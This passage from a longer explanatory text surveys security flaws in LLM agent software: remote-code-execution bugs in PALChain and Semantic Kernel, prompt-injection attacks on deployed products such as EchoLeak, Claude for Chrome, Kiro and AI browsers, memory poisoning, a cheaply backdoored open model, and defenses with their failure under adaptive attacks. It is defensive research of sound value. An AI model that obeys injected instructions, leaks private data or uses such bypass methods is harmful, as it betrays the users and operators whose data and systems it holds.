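The agent framework LangChain turned the PAL method into a ready-made component called PALChain. PALChain sent the user's question to a model, received a Python program and ran it unchecked. Two of its built-in prompts, for math problems and for questions about colored objects, matched tasks from the original PAL experiments.

Chen and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that generated code could contain dangerous commands, such as one that deletes a directory. They stopped their programs from importing any additional Python modules, which are packages of ready-made code. They said this worked reasonably well for math but might be too restrictive for other tasks.

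GitLab's *CVE-2023-36258* (2023), published on July 3, records the first PALChain flaw. (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalog of software flaws.) The flaw let an attacker use PALChain to run any code, without an account or any action by another user, and was rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. A second entry with the same rating, INCIBE's *CVE-2023-36095* (2023), followed in August and listed the math and colored-object prompts as affected.

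*Impact of remote-code execution vulnerability in LangChain* (2023), a blog post by a developer whose own project used the framework, describes two ways this design can fail. The model might write destructive code by mistake, or a user might use prompt injection to make it do so. The developer thought the second was much worse. The post also mentions a similar flaw in another LangChain component, used for solving math problems, that had been public since April without an official fix.

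LangChain dealt with the first PALChain entry by removing the component from its main package. According to Safety, a database of software flaws, this happened in version 0.0.247, and PALChain moved to a separate package called langchain-experimental. LangChain said it had moved every component that had raised CVEs so that the main package could become more reliable while experiments continued elsewhere. The move protected users of the main package who didn't need PALChain, but those who did still had a component that ran model-written code.

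In its new package, PALChain could check a program for import statements and for calls to four forbidden functions before running it. On September 1, 2023, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks told LangChain they had found a way around these checks. The next day, LangChain put a warning on the package's download page, and it later extended the list of forbidden functions. The bypass is listed as CVE-2023-44467.

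GitLab's *CVE-2024-27444*, published in February 2024, records a way around the longer list. Safety lists another entry from that year, CVE-2024-38459, and describes the series of fixes as incomplete. In the package's notice, LangChain warns developers that parts of it may be dangerous outside a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, and that code without a security notice isn't necessarily safe.

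### Why forbidding commands wasn't enough

A list of forbidden commands checks only a program's text, but the danger is in what the program does when it runs. A Python program can reach the same function in many ways, some of them hard to foresee, and an attacker needs only one that the list misses. No automatic check can determine for every possible program whether it will ever take a particular action.

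Longer blocklists also reject more harmless programs. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from LlamaIndex, which ran database queries written by a model. An attacker could use such a query to create files on the machine. When the researchers asked an AI coding agent to repair the flaw, it wrote a filter for dangerous keywords, which also rejected harmless queries containing one of those words. LlamaIndex's developers had instead set the database to refuse the dangerous action, however the query was written.

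The researchers tested 20 combinations of repair tool and model on flaws of this kind. On average, a combination repaired 25.8% of them. Depending on the tool, 27% to 44% of the failed repairs left the software working normally but still open to some version of the attack. A developer who tested only normal use, or only the original attack, could easily accept such a repair.

A list of permitted operations is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because any operation the author forgot to list is blocked by default. A permitted list suits a calculator, which needs little more than arithmetic, but a short one would block much of the work of a general data-analysis agent, whose users may ask for almost any operation.

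### Two flaws in Semantic Kernel

On May 7, 2026, Microsoft disclosed two flaws it had fixed in Semantic Kernel, its open-source agent framework. An attacker could use either one to reach the machine running the agent through an injected prompt.

The first, CVE-2026-26030, was in a search function. Microsoft's researchers demonstrated it on an agent that finds hotels. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls a search tool with "Paris" as the city. The framework inserted that value into a short Python expression, which it evaluated to select matching records. This was safe only if the value was plain data, and an attacker who could influence the model could get it to supply code instead. The researchers used a single prompt to make the agent start another program on its host machine. A schema check wouldn't have prevented this, because a city name and a line of code are both strings.

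The framework's developers had tried to prevent such attacks by accepting only one form of expression, rejecting a list of dangerous names and removing Python's built-in functions before evaluating anything. The researchers got past all three measures. The fix relies mainly on lists of what an expression may contain, such as comparisons, arithmetic and a few safe functions, with a list of forbidden attributes as an extra layer. The flaw affected agents that used the in-memory store's filter with versions of the Python package before 1.39.4.

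The second flaw, CVE-2026-25592, let an attacker escape a sandbox. Semantic Kernel can run model-written Python in an isolated session in Microsoft's cloud, and helper functions on the host move files in and out of that session. In the .NET version of the framework, the developers accidentally exposed the download helper to the model as a tool, and it accepted any destination on the host. An injected prompt could therefore make the agent create a harmful file in the sandbox and save it where the host would run it at the next sign-in. The upload helper had a similar weakness in both versions, which could let an attacker copy passwords or keys from the host into the sandbox.

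Version 1.71.0 removed the download helper from the model's tools. It also added a destination check for developers who call the helper from their own code. Microsoft added similar protections for uploads, but developers must enable them.

Updating the software doesn't show whether someone exploited a flaw before the update. Microsoft therefore advises operators to examine the host's records for the whole time it ran a vulnerable version. If they find suspicious activity, they should replace any credentials the agent could reach.

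Microsoft argues that in both cases the model worked as designed, turning language into tool calls, and that the fault was in the software that trusted its output. The company advises treating any parameter the model can influence as if an attacker had written it. This is a good rule for protecting the host because it would keep the text of an invoice email from running as code, but it can't prevent the overpayment, since a properly formed number can still be false.

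### How common these flaws are

*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) reports the first systematic search for remote code execution (RCE) flaws in these apps, which let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. The researchers' tool, LLMSmith, traces paths through a framework's source code from the functions that developers call to those that run code. It found 51 such paths in 11 frameworks, 44 of which could let an attacker run arbitrary code. From these, the researchers identified 20 flaws, including CVE-2023-36095 in PALChain. Nineteen let an attacker run code, and one let an attacker read and write files. Developers confirmed 17 of the 20.

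The researchers then attacked 51 public applications as a hostile user would. They found 24 by searching public source code for vulnerable functions and 27 by searching app markets.

| Outcome | Found through source code | Found in app markets |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker could run code | 13 | 3 |
| Attacker could alter a database query | 1 | 0 |
| App malfunctioned | 7 | 6 |
| App couldn't run code | 1 | 9 |
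| App restricted what users could enter | 1 | 2 |
| App protected itself when running code | 0 | 2 |
| Other or unknown | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 24 | 27 |

The attacks succeeded on 17 of the 51 apps, or 33%. This understates the danger to working apps that run generated code, because 13 of the 51 malfunctioned and another 10 couldn't run code. Among the remaining 28, the success rate was 61%. The flaw was more common among the 51 apps than among AI apps generally, because the researchers had chosen the 51 for using vulnerable functions.

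In 14 of the 16 apps where the researchers could run code, they could also gain lasting remote control of the server, and in four they could become its administrator. An attacker with that much access can harm the app's other users. On their own copy of an app, the researchers showed that they could change its answers and steal the access keys users typed in.

These apps date from the early years of the field, and some were experiments. More recently, Ma and colleagues collected 2,888 published flaws in 230 open-source AI components and had five researchers check whether exploiting each flaw required the model to take part. This was true of only 41. In 20 of these, the software ran code or an expression that the model had written. In 7 the software ran a database query written by the model, in 7 the attack depended on the model's choice of tool or parameters, and the other 7 involved the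 display or processing of the model's output.

So most flaws in AI software are ordinary ones, such as letting a user open the wrong file, but the 41 were unusually serious, with 51.2% rated critical. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 36% to 66%. The ratings measure how much damage an attack could do, not how often anyone attempts one.

Security research has paid little attention to the running of generated code. In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) reviewed 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025, and three of them (3.5%) were about code execution.

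### What isolation limits

Developers who can't reliably recognize a harmful program can still restrict what any program can reach. This isolation makes M in the formula smaller. The usual measures protect against different things, so developers often combine them.

| Measure | What it limits | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Access to the host's files and other programs | Misuse anything inside the sandbox, or a tool that moves data across its boundary |
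| Restricted interpreter | The operations a program can carry out | Misuse a permitted operation, or find a gap in the restrictions |
| No network access | Sending data out or fetching more code | Damage local files, or put secrets into the program's answer |
| Short-lived credentials | How long stolen credentials remain useful | Use them before they expire |

Liu and colleagues found that isolation helped when it was strong enough. The agent Auto-GPT ran each program in its own container, a lightweight kind of sandbox, and LLMSmith found no usable flaw in it. But other researchers had earlier found that an attacker could escape Auto-GPT's container by overwriting its configuration file. Liu and colleagues also escaped from the home-made restricted environment in PandasAI, a data-analysis framework.

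The two protected apps in the study ran the generated code in the user's browser instead of on the server. Liu and colleagues consider this a fundamental solution, although it is slow to load and supports fewer libraries. It protects the server, and a hostile user can attack only their own browser. But if the hostile text came from a document, the code would run in the browser of an innocent user, who would have to rely on the browser's restrictions.

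Coding agents need more access than a math app because their users want them to change files and install software. *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills* (2026) tested attacks through skill files that contain no ready-made malicious code. In Claude Code, which restricts the system calls programs can make, an attack meant to run harmful code succeeded in 2.67% of cases with the model GLM-5. The paper attributes this low rate to the restrictions, but the same attack succeeded in 64.33% of cases with MiniMax-M2.7 under the same restrictions, so the model must account for much of the difference.

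Attack success also depended on the environment. For GPT-5.4 mini, one measure of it was about 44% in Claude Code, 65% in OpenClaw and 78% in Codex. The restrictions were less effective against data theft, because the stolen data left in network requests that resembled ordinary usage reports. Blocking all network access would stop those requests, but would also stop the agent from downloading packages that many coding tasks need.

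An agent's own software can also contain flaws, and it often runs outside any sandbox. OpenClaw runs directly on its user's computer, with access to files, stored passwords and messaging apps. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) assembled a test set of 446 published security advisories about OpenClaw's source code. The paper's automatic scanner needed a lot of manual checking to separate real flaws from false alarms. The reliability of a sandbox for generated code depends on the software that starts it, passes files to it and acts on its results.

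These measures don't ensure that the computed answer is correct. A program that multiplies $1,240 by 1.2 needs no files, network access or credentials, so it returns $1,488 even in a perfect sandbox. The assistant then passes that number to the transfer tool, which is outside the sandbox and has permission to pay. Running the program again would produce the same number. Having the model write the program before it reads the email wouldn't help if the email stated a false total. To catch the overpayment, the firm would have to compare the amount with a record the outsider couldn't change, such as its own purchase order.

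## Documented attacks on deployed agents

Most success rates reported so far come from test environments. A shipped product also has the vendor's filters, the customer's data and the permissions the customer has granted. Since 2025, security researchers have repeatedly shown that attacks can work on shipped products too. Other people have started planting hostile text on public websites, but so far there is much more evidence of attempts than of losses.

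### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's own emails and files. It searches for relevant material and adds what it finds to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs told Microsoft that an attacker could steal data from Copilot by sending one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is now listed as CVE-2025-32711.

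Copilot could read sensitive information from the user's connected Microsoft 365 services, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Its answers could contain web addresses, so it could leak this information without a tool for sending messages. Willison (2025) describes the general method, which he had already seen in about a dozen products, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. Injected instructions lead the system to put private data into a link, and the data reaches the attacker's server when someone follows the link.

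EchoLeak was more serious because the victim didn't have to click anything or open the email. Copilot only had to retrieve the email while answering a question. The email then entered Copilot's input as an observation and influenced its answer. Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that the attack also had to get past several protections, including Microsoft's classifier for injected text and its link filter.

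Microsoft finished its patch in May 2025, about four months after the report, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft published an advisory in June, and the flaw was rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Customers didn't have to do anything, because Copilot is a hosted service. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw maliciously. A victim would have had trouble noticing such a theft, but Microsoft is better placed than its customers to look for one because it runs the service.

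### Four findings from July 2026

In *AI agent security*, an article for The Next Web, Constantin (2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four ways in about ten days, and that the underlying flaw was the same. The findings have less in common than the article suggests. They concern Anthropic's browser extension, changes to connectors, poisoned memories and a cheap backdoor in an open model.

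Claude for Chrome, also called Claude in Chrome, is an extension that lets Claude work in a user's browser, including on websites where the user is signed in. Manifold Security found that another extension with access to Anthropic's website could start one of nine fixed tasks in Claude for Chrome, because the software didn't properly verify that the user had started the task. Three of those tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar.

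By default, the user had to approve the task before Claude read anything. If the user had turned on "Act without asking" mode, the task ran without approval. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 with the default setting and 9.6 with that mode on.

Anthropic's response was incomplete. In May, after the security company LayerX reported a flaw that let other extensions send Claude any text, Anthropic restricted what those extensions could request. Manifold reported the remaining problem on May 21, and Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the cause under LayerX's earlier report. The Hacker News (2026) found the weakness still present in the version released on July 7 and reported that there was no patch as of July 14. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* advised users to turn off "Act without asking" and review their other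 extensions.

The second finding is a count of changes, not an attack. For *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, PromptArmor tracked the connectors that link the two assistants to outside services, from mid-May to the end of June. Of 2,517 connectors, 931 (37%) changed. Suppliers rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions, and 21 connectors that had been read-only gained tools that could create, edit or delete content. Slack's connector went from 14 tools to 32.

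The nine-minute figure covers the whole catalog, so it works out to fewer than three changes per connector in six weeks. Most were presumably ordinary product updates, and PromptArmor sells a service that monitors such changes. But the count shows that the weakness in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration, where a tool changed after the user approved it, is common in practice. During the study, 283 connectors also began adding their own standing instructions to the model's input, using a field that ChatGPT had recently introduced.

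The third finding concerns memory poisoning, the subject of several papers that month. Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026) describes GhostWriter, an attack in which hostile text enters an agent's memory through a tool and takes effect later. According to Promptfoo, the systems at risk are personal assistants that save material from emails or calendar events, including those built on memory software such as Mem0 and Letta. The weakness is therefore in a common design rather than one vendor's product.

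In the fourth case, Katie Paxton-Fear altered an open model so that it would execute remote code. This took ten malicious training examples and cost less than $100, according to ThreatCluster. For an attack to succeed, someone would then have to download the altered model and use it in an agent. In *The Mole in the Model*, Kaplan (2026) warns that companies that run open models on their own machines to keep their data private are protected from an untrustworthy network, but not from an untrustworthy model with access to their tools.

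In the notation used earlier, an agent draws its next action from π( · | T, C, Hₜ ). Each of the four findings concerns a different term.

| Finding | What an attacker would need | Term affected | What would address it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome | A malicious extension in the victim's browser | The task, T | Verifying that the user started the task |
| Connector changes | Control of a connector | The tool specification, C | New approval after a change |
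| Poisoned memory | A way to send the agent an email or calendar event | The history, Hₜ | Control over what the agent saves and retrieves |
| Backdoored model | A victim who downloads the model | The policy, π | Verifying where the model came from |

In all four cases, an agent could act with its user's authority on something whose origin nobody had properly verified. The flaws are separate, so fixing any one of them would leave the other three.

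Adversa AI goes further than Constantin, writing that four teams released working exploits that month and that attackers always got in through "content the agent read, not code the attacker ran". If these are the same four findings, the description fits only the memory attack. In the Claude for Chrome case, the attacker's code runs in another extension, and the model receives a prompt that Anthropic wrote. Manifold classified the flaw as indirect prompt injection, but no hostile text has to reach the model. Adversa AI's list of the four also appears to count the Claude for Chrome flaw twice and leave out the backdoor.

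### Attacks that do share a pattern

Adversa AI attributes the July findings to what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. EchoLeak fits this pattern well, and so do four flaws that researchers disclosed between January 7 and 15, 2026. According to Breached.company, they affected IBM Bob, Superhuman AI, Notion AI and Anthropic's Claude Cowork. Each let an attacker use injected instructions to steal data. Willison (2026) credits Superhuman with treating its flaw as a high priority and fixing it. The data had left through a Google domain that Superhuman allowed for images but that could also store data sent to it.

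Another attack, in July, exploited Claude's memory feature, which let Claude read personal details it had saved about a user. Claude could also open web pages and follow their links. Its memory contained nothing false, but a researcher built a web page that misled Claude about how it had to navigate the site. The page was an observation, and it influenced which tool Claude called and the address in each call. By choosing which links to follow, Claude gradually spelled out the user's name, home city and employer to the site's owner.

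Willison reports that Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally and paid no reward. Anthropic then removed Claude's ability to follow links in the pages it fetched. This closed the leak but made Claude less useful for research, which normally involves following links.

### Attacks that create or extend an agent

AgentForger let an attacker create a new agent, whereas most of these attacks influenced an agent the victim had set up. The security research group Zenity Labs found that a manipulated link to ChatGPT could create an agent under an employee's account. According to Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider*, the agent could use every application the employee had already connected, including email, calendar, cloud storage, Slack and Teams. It could steal data, collect login codes and impersonate the employee.

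The attacker wrote the agent's standing instructions, so they controlled T from the start. The new agent skipped the approval steps that normally protect sensitive actions, according to The Decoder, and checked the attacker's inbox for orders every five minutes. The employee had to click only once, and the agent could keep working long afterwards. OpenAI patched the flaw by June 8, 2026, according to Aviatrix.

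Researchers at the security company Intezer used a web page to add an attacker's MCP server to Amazon's coding tool Kiro. Kiro could read web pages and edit files on a developer's computer, including the file that lists its MCP servers. The researchers hid text on a page in letters too small to see. When Kiro read the page, it added the attacker's server to the file, and the server then started automatically with the developer's privileges.

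The attack used one observation to change C, the tool specification, which would affect later tasks as well. Amazon fixed the flaw, now listed as CVE-2026-10591, in Kiro version 0.11.130. Unlike Copilot users, Kiro users had to be running the new version to be protected.

Adversa AI's list includes a study of seven sandbox escapes in four coding tools (Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity). The agents usually wrote a file that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran, and rarely broke out directly. As with the Semantic Kernel flaws, much of the danger came from ordinary software that acted on what the model wrote.

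### AI browsers

An agent in a browser has unusually broad access because it works in sessions where the user is already signed in. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity Labs demonstrated attacks on five such agents: Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot in Microsoft Edge. According to Notebookcheck, the hostile text arrived in ordinary content such as an email, a calendar invitation or a social media comment. Each agent took in the text as an observation, which changed its next actions.

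The most serious demonstrations began with everyday requests. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, when a user asked Claude in Chrome to summarize an inbox, one email led it to leak Gmail data, share the user's Google Drive with the attacker and give up control of the user's Slack, X and Claude accounts. CTech reports that a calendar invitation gave researchers access to local files and a password manager through Comet. An attacker who gets into a password manager can reach accounts the agent was never connected to.

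Zenity began telling the affected vendors about individual issues in late 2025 and early 2026, according to PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval*. These demonstrations show what a successful attack can do, but not how often attacks succeed. Two months after OpenAI released Atlas, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had said some attacks on AI browsers would probably persist.

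Other browser extensions are a separate risk. In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described research in which malicious extensions manipulated agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome. This resembles Manifold's finding. A model that resisted every hostile email could still be vulnerable to them, because the attacker is already inside the browser.

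### Hostile text on the public web

Researchers carried out all the attacks described so far in this section. To find out whether others were trying, Google searched for known patterns of injected instructions in Common Crawl, an archive of the public web that collects two to three billion pages a month. The search covered mostly static pages such as blogs, forums and comment sections and left out social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

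According to *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* (2026), most of the prompt injections Google found were unsophisticated. Some site owners were playing pranks or running experiments, and others wanted to improve their search rankings or keep AI systems away from their pages. A few pages carried instructions meant to steal data, and some carried commands that would delete every file on a user's machine, though Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work.

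Malicious detections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to a summary on daily.dev. At that rate, they would triple in a year. The percentage alone doesn't show how many there were, since a rise from 100 pages to 132 and a rise from 100,000 to 132,000 are both 32%.

In the same week, the security company Forcepoint published ten examples that it had found by searching for phrases common in injections and had verified on live websites. Their aims included financial fraud, destroying data and stealing the keys that give programs access to online services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, a machine-written analysis, infers that the attackers had organized tools because several sites shared templates, but people copying the same prank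 would also produce shared templates.

Unit 42, the threat research group at Palo Alto Networks, reported 22 techniques for building such text. It found one page with 24 injection attempts, according to VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*. It also reported its first case of someone using hidden text to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. This attack has a commercial motive, and a small increase in approved advertisements could cover the cost of the attack.

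Later reports describe criminals more directly. Gurucul's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) describes fake payment and cryptocurrency sites with hidden instructions for agents. The sites' operators manipulated search results and registered misspellings of real web addresses to attract visitors. Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (August 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

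These counts measure attempts, because finding hostile text on a page doesn't show that an agent read and obeyed it. Searches for known phrases include jokes and harmless experiments but miss attacks written as plain requests. Scans of public pages also don't cover private inboxes, where the EchoLeak email would have arrived, so there could be victims that these methods can't detect.

It can also be unclear who counts as an attacker. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, point out that a site's owner, its contributors and outside adversaries can all embed instructions in its pages. Microsoft (2026) warned in February about "Summarize with AI" buttons that plant a company's marketing claims in an assistant's memory. In its fictional example, a finance director clicks such a button on a blog post. Weeks later, the assistant recommends the blog's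 preferred supplier, and the director's company signs a contract worth millions. The director would probably never learn that the button had influenced the recommendation. Microsoft adds that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behavior reported earlier, because protections had changed.

### How the cases compare with benchmarks

Real attackers usually know less about the agent's task and tools than the participants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena did, and they may get no reply to learn from when an attempt fails. But they can send the same text to thousands of people.

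If an attacker sends a text to N targets, the expected number of successes is

N × P(reached) × P(followed | reached) × P(able | followed)

where the last factor is the chance that the agent has the permissions the attack requires. Suppose someone sends 10,000 emails, 20% reach an agent, 0.5% of those agents obey, and half of these have the necessary access. The attacker can expect five successes (10,000 × 0.20 × 0.005 × 0.5). These numbers are invented, but they show how an attack that nearly always fails could still be worth the trouble.

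The best-known benchmarks mainly measure how often a model follows instructions in text that it reads. When Anthropic launched Claude for Chrome in August 2025, test attacks had succeeded nearly a quarter of the time, according to *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*. Anthropic first limited the extension to 1,000 subscribers, which reduced the number of people exposed but did not make the model more resistant. The extension is now open to every paid subscriber, so a similar success rate would put many more people at risk.

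A better model doesn't necessarily help when the flaw is in the software around it. Manifold's attack worked whichever Claude model the user had selected. A benchmark that tested only the models would have missed the attack, and could also miss how Kiro started a new server automatically.

An agent's permissions determine how much damage a successful attack can do. Mayur Sewani, a Forcepoint researcher, told Infosecurity Magazine that a browser assistant that can only summarize pages is low-risk. That is reasonable if the assistant sees only public pages, but the EchoLeak attack stole data using only an assistant's answers. PromptArmor judges a connector's risk by the untrusted content it brings in, the sensitive data it exposes and the actions it allows. By that test, a question-answering assistant with access to a whole company's mail may be more dangerous than an agent that can make payments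 from an account holding $50.

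## Defenses and how they hold up

Suppose a stranger again emails the firm a hidden instruction to forward its correspondence. The assistant's developer could mark or filter the email before the model reads it, or choose a model trained to disregard such instructions. The developer could also check each tool call before it runs, make the assistant commit to a plan before it opens any email, or remove its permission to email outsiders. Each measure blocks some attacks, but most also stop the assistant from doing some of its ordinary work. Several measures that performed almost perfectly in their inventors' tests failed once attackers designed their text to get past them.

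### Marking and filtering the text

The simplest defenses change only the prompt. A developer can put markers around a tool's output to show that it is data, or repeat the user's request after it. Detectors use a separate model to read the output and stop the agent if the output appears to contain an injected instruction. A tool filter uses a model to decide which tools the task needs, based on the user's request and not the tool's output, and blocks the rest.

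*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared these measures on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. The table shows the results for GPT-4o against the most effective of four fixed styles of attack. It includes the paper's own defense, also called MELON, which checks the agent's actions.

| Defense | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
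| None | 51.0% | 80.4% | 54.1% |
| Markers around tool output | 43.6% | 82.5% | 56.9% |
| Repeating the user's request | 28.9% | 83.5% | 68.8% |
| Tool filter | 6.5% | 66.0% | 61.2% |
| Small trained detector | 8.4% | 38.1% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4o as detector | 2.5% | 81.4% | 11.1% |
| MELON | 1.0% | 68.0% | 32.9% |
| MELON, with the request repeated | 1.3% | 76.3% | 52.5% |

Markers and repetition did not reduce the number of tasks completed, but many attacks still got through. The small detector flagged 62% of harmless tasks, which would make it unusable in most offices. GPT-4o raised no false alarms as a detector, but the agent completed only 11% of its tasks under attack because each detection ended the task. An attacker who only wanted to block payment of the supplier's invoice could set off the detector on purpose.

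The tool filter did well with GPT-4o, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks o3-mini completed from 58% to 4%. The filter also can't stop an attack that uses a tool the task requires. For example, the invoice assistant needs the transfer tool, so the filter would leave that tool available to an attacker.

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. More flexible filters do better on public tests. *Indirect Prompt Injections* describes two "firewalls", one that trims what an agent sends to its tools and one that cleans what they return. On four public benchmarks, including AgentDojo and InjecAgent, the pair either stopped every attack or had the lowest attack success rate. The attacks in these benchmarks are probably too easy if such a simple defense does this well.

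### Training the model to rank its sources

Unlike a detector that ends the task, a model that ignores an injected instruction can still finish what the user asked for, such as paying an invoice. Developers therefore train models on examples where sources give conflicting instructions, and reward them for following the higher-ranked source, with tool outputs ranked lowest. Related methods, such as StruQ and SecAlign, train a model on data that contains injected instructions so that it learns to complete the original task anyway.

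Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* that instruction ranking and SecAlign held up notably well against static attacks, which use text written in advance. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign for agents.

Training a model to prioritize instructions from higher-authority sources adds no model calls when the agent runs. But only someone who can train the model can use this defense, so most customers depend on their vendor for it. It also does little against a hostile tool description, which has high authority, or a false account number, which contains no instruction.

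### Checking the action before it runs

A defense that checks the agent's next action can ignore attacks the model has already resisted. MELON tests whether the action depends on the user's request by running the step again with the request masked. If the agent still makes the same tool call, the call probably came from something the agent read.

In the notation used earlier, the normal run draws its action from π( · | T, C, Hₜ ). The masked run replaces the task T with a neutral one, T₀, such as summarizing the material and carrying out any instructions in it. It also replaces the history with only the observations so far, Oₜ:

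aₜ ~ π( · | T, C, Hₜ ) and a′ₜ ~ π( · | T₀, C, Oₜ )

MELON stops the agent if aₜ closely resembles any tool call from the current masked run or an earlier one. It checks earlier runs because a masked agent has no task of its own and may obey an injected instruction sooner than the normal agent does. In the invoice example, both runs might try to forward the mailbox, so MELON would block that call. Only the normal run would try to pay the supplier, so MELON would allow the payment even if it went to the wrong account. This is why MELON caught so few of the wrong values in FactAuthBench.

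MELON's extra run roughly doubles the number of model calls. With GPT-4o, MELON also stopped nine of the 97 harmless tasks. All nine asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as an online to-do list, and Zhu and colleagues argue that these were real security risks rather than errors. That is reasonable, but the users' tasks still don't get done. The researchers also examined 66 attacks that had evaded MELON and found that 73% succeeded through the agent's reply, for example by getting it to recommend an expensive purchase. MELON can't detect these attacks because it compares only tool calls.

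The paper calls the defense provable because adding more masked runs reduces a bound on its errors. If n different masks each give an attack a similarity score between 0 and 1, with an expected value μ above the alarm threshold θ, then

P(miss) ≤ exp( −2n(μ − θ)² )

With 100 masks, μ = 0.7 and θ = 0.5, the bound is about 0.03%. But it assumes that errors are independent across masks, even though every masked run uses the same model and the same email. It also treats μ as fixed, while an attacker can look for text that lowers it.

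A check also has to block the attacks it detects and preserve the user's task. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails, models that judge an agent's plan and warn it about risks. Existing guardrails detected 58.6% of prompt injections on average. Of the attacks they detected, they blocked fewer than 37.3%, and the agent preserved the user's task in fewer than 2.3% of cases.

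The TRIAD guardrail can let an action proceed, refuse it, or tell the agent what is wrong and have it revise the plan. On one benchmark of indirect injections, TRIAD cut the attack success rate on Qwen3-32B from 99.5% to 6.1% and raised the share of completed user tasks from 1.6% to 61.6%. An older guardrail in the same framework lowered attack success slightly further, to 4.2%, but the agent refused 95% of the time and completed almost none of its tasks. On GPT-5.1, which was more resistant to begin with, TRIAD cut attack success from 27.4% to 11.4% without reducing completed tasks.

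### Attacks designed for the defense

Most of these figures come from tests in which the attacker did not try to get around the defense. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against adaptive attacks, which are designed to get around the defense being tested. Ten of the defenses were designed mainly or partly for prompt injection, and the other two for jailbreaking. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

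| Defense | Method | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detectors | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| MELON | Masked second run | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

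Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's static attacks, and Meta-SecAlign had let through 2%. Another defense, Data Sentinel, checks whether outside text stops a model from repeating a secret key. The researchers bypassed it in every case and got the model to do the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy.

They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. The participants collectively broke all of a selected set of scenarios and defenses, while an automated search broke 69%. Many successful texts didn't look harmful, which helps explain why detectors missed them. Blocking such texts would also have blocked more harmless ones.

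Readers can't use these rates to rank the defenses, because the researchers used each defense's own test and whichever attack seemed most promising against it. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and, for the detectors, access to the detector's confidence score. A criminal sending one email to a company would usually have neither. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, the kind Google mostly found on the public web. The results do show that none of the 12 defenses reliably stops a determined attacker.

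As recently as April 2026, Geng, Yin and colleagues wrote in *PIArena* that many defenses first reported as effective had later proved less robust on varied data and attacks.

### Training against an attacker that learns

Nasr and colleagues compare the trained defenses with early work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. Generating new attacks while the model was learning worked better there, at least against the kinds of attack used in training.

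OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) applies this idea to language models by training an attacking model, also called GPT-Red, alongside a varied group of defending models. OpenAI rewarded the attacker for causing a failure and the defenders for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new methods. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and keeps the attacking model internal.

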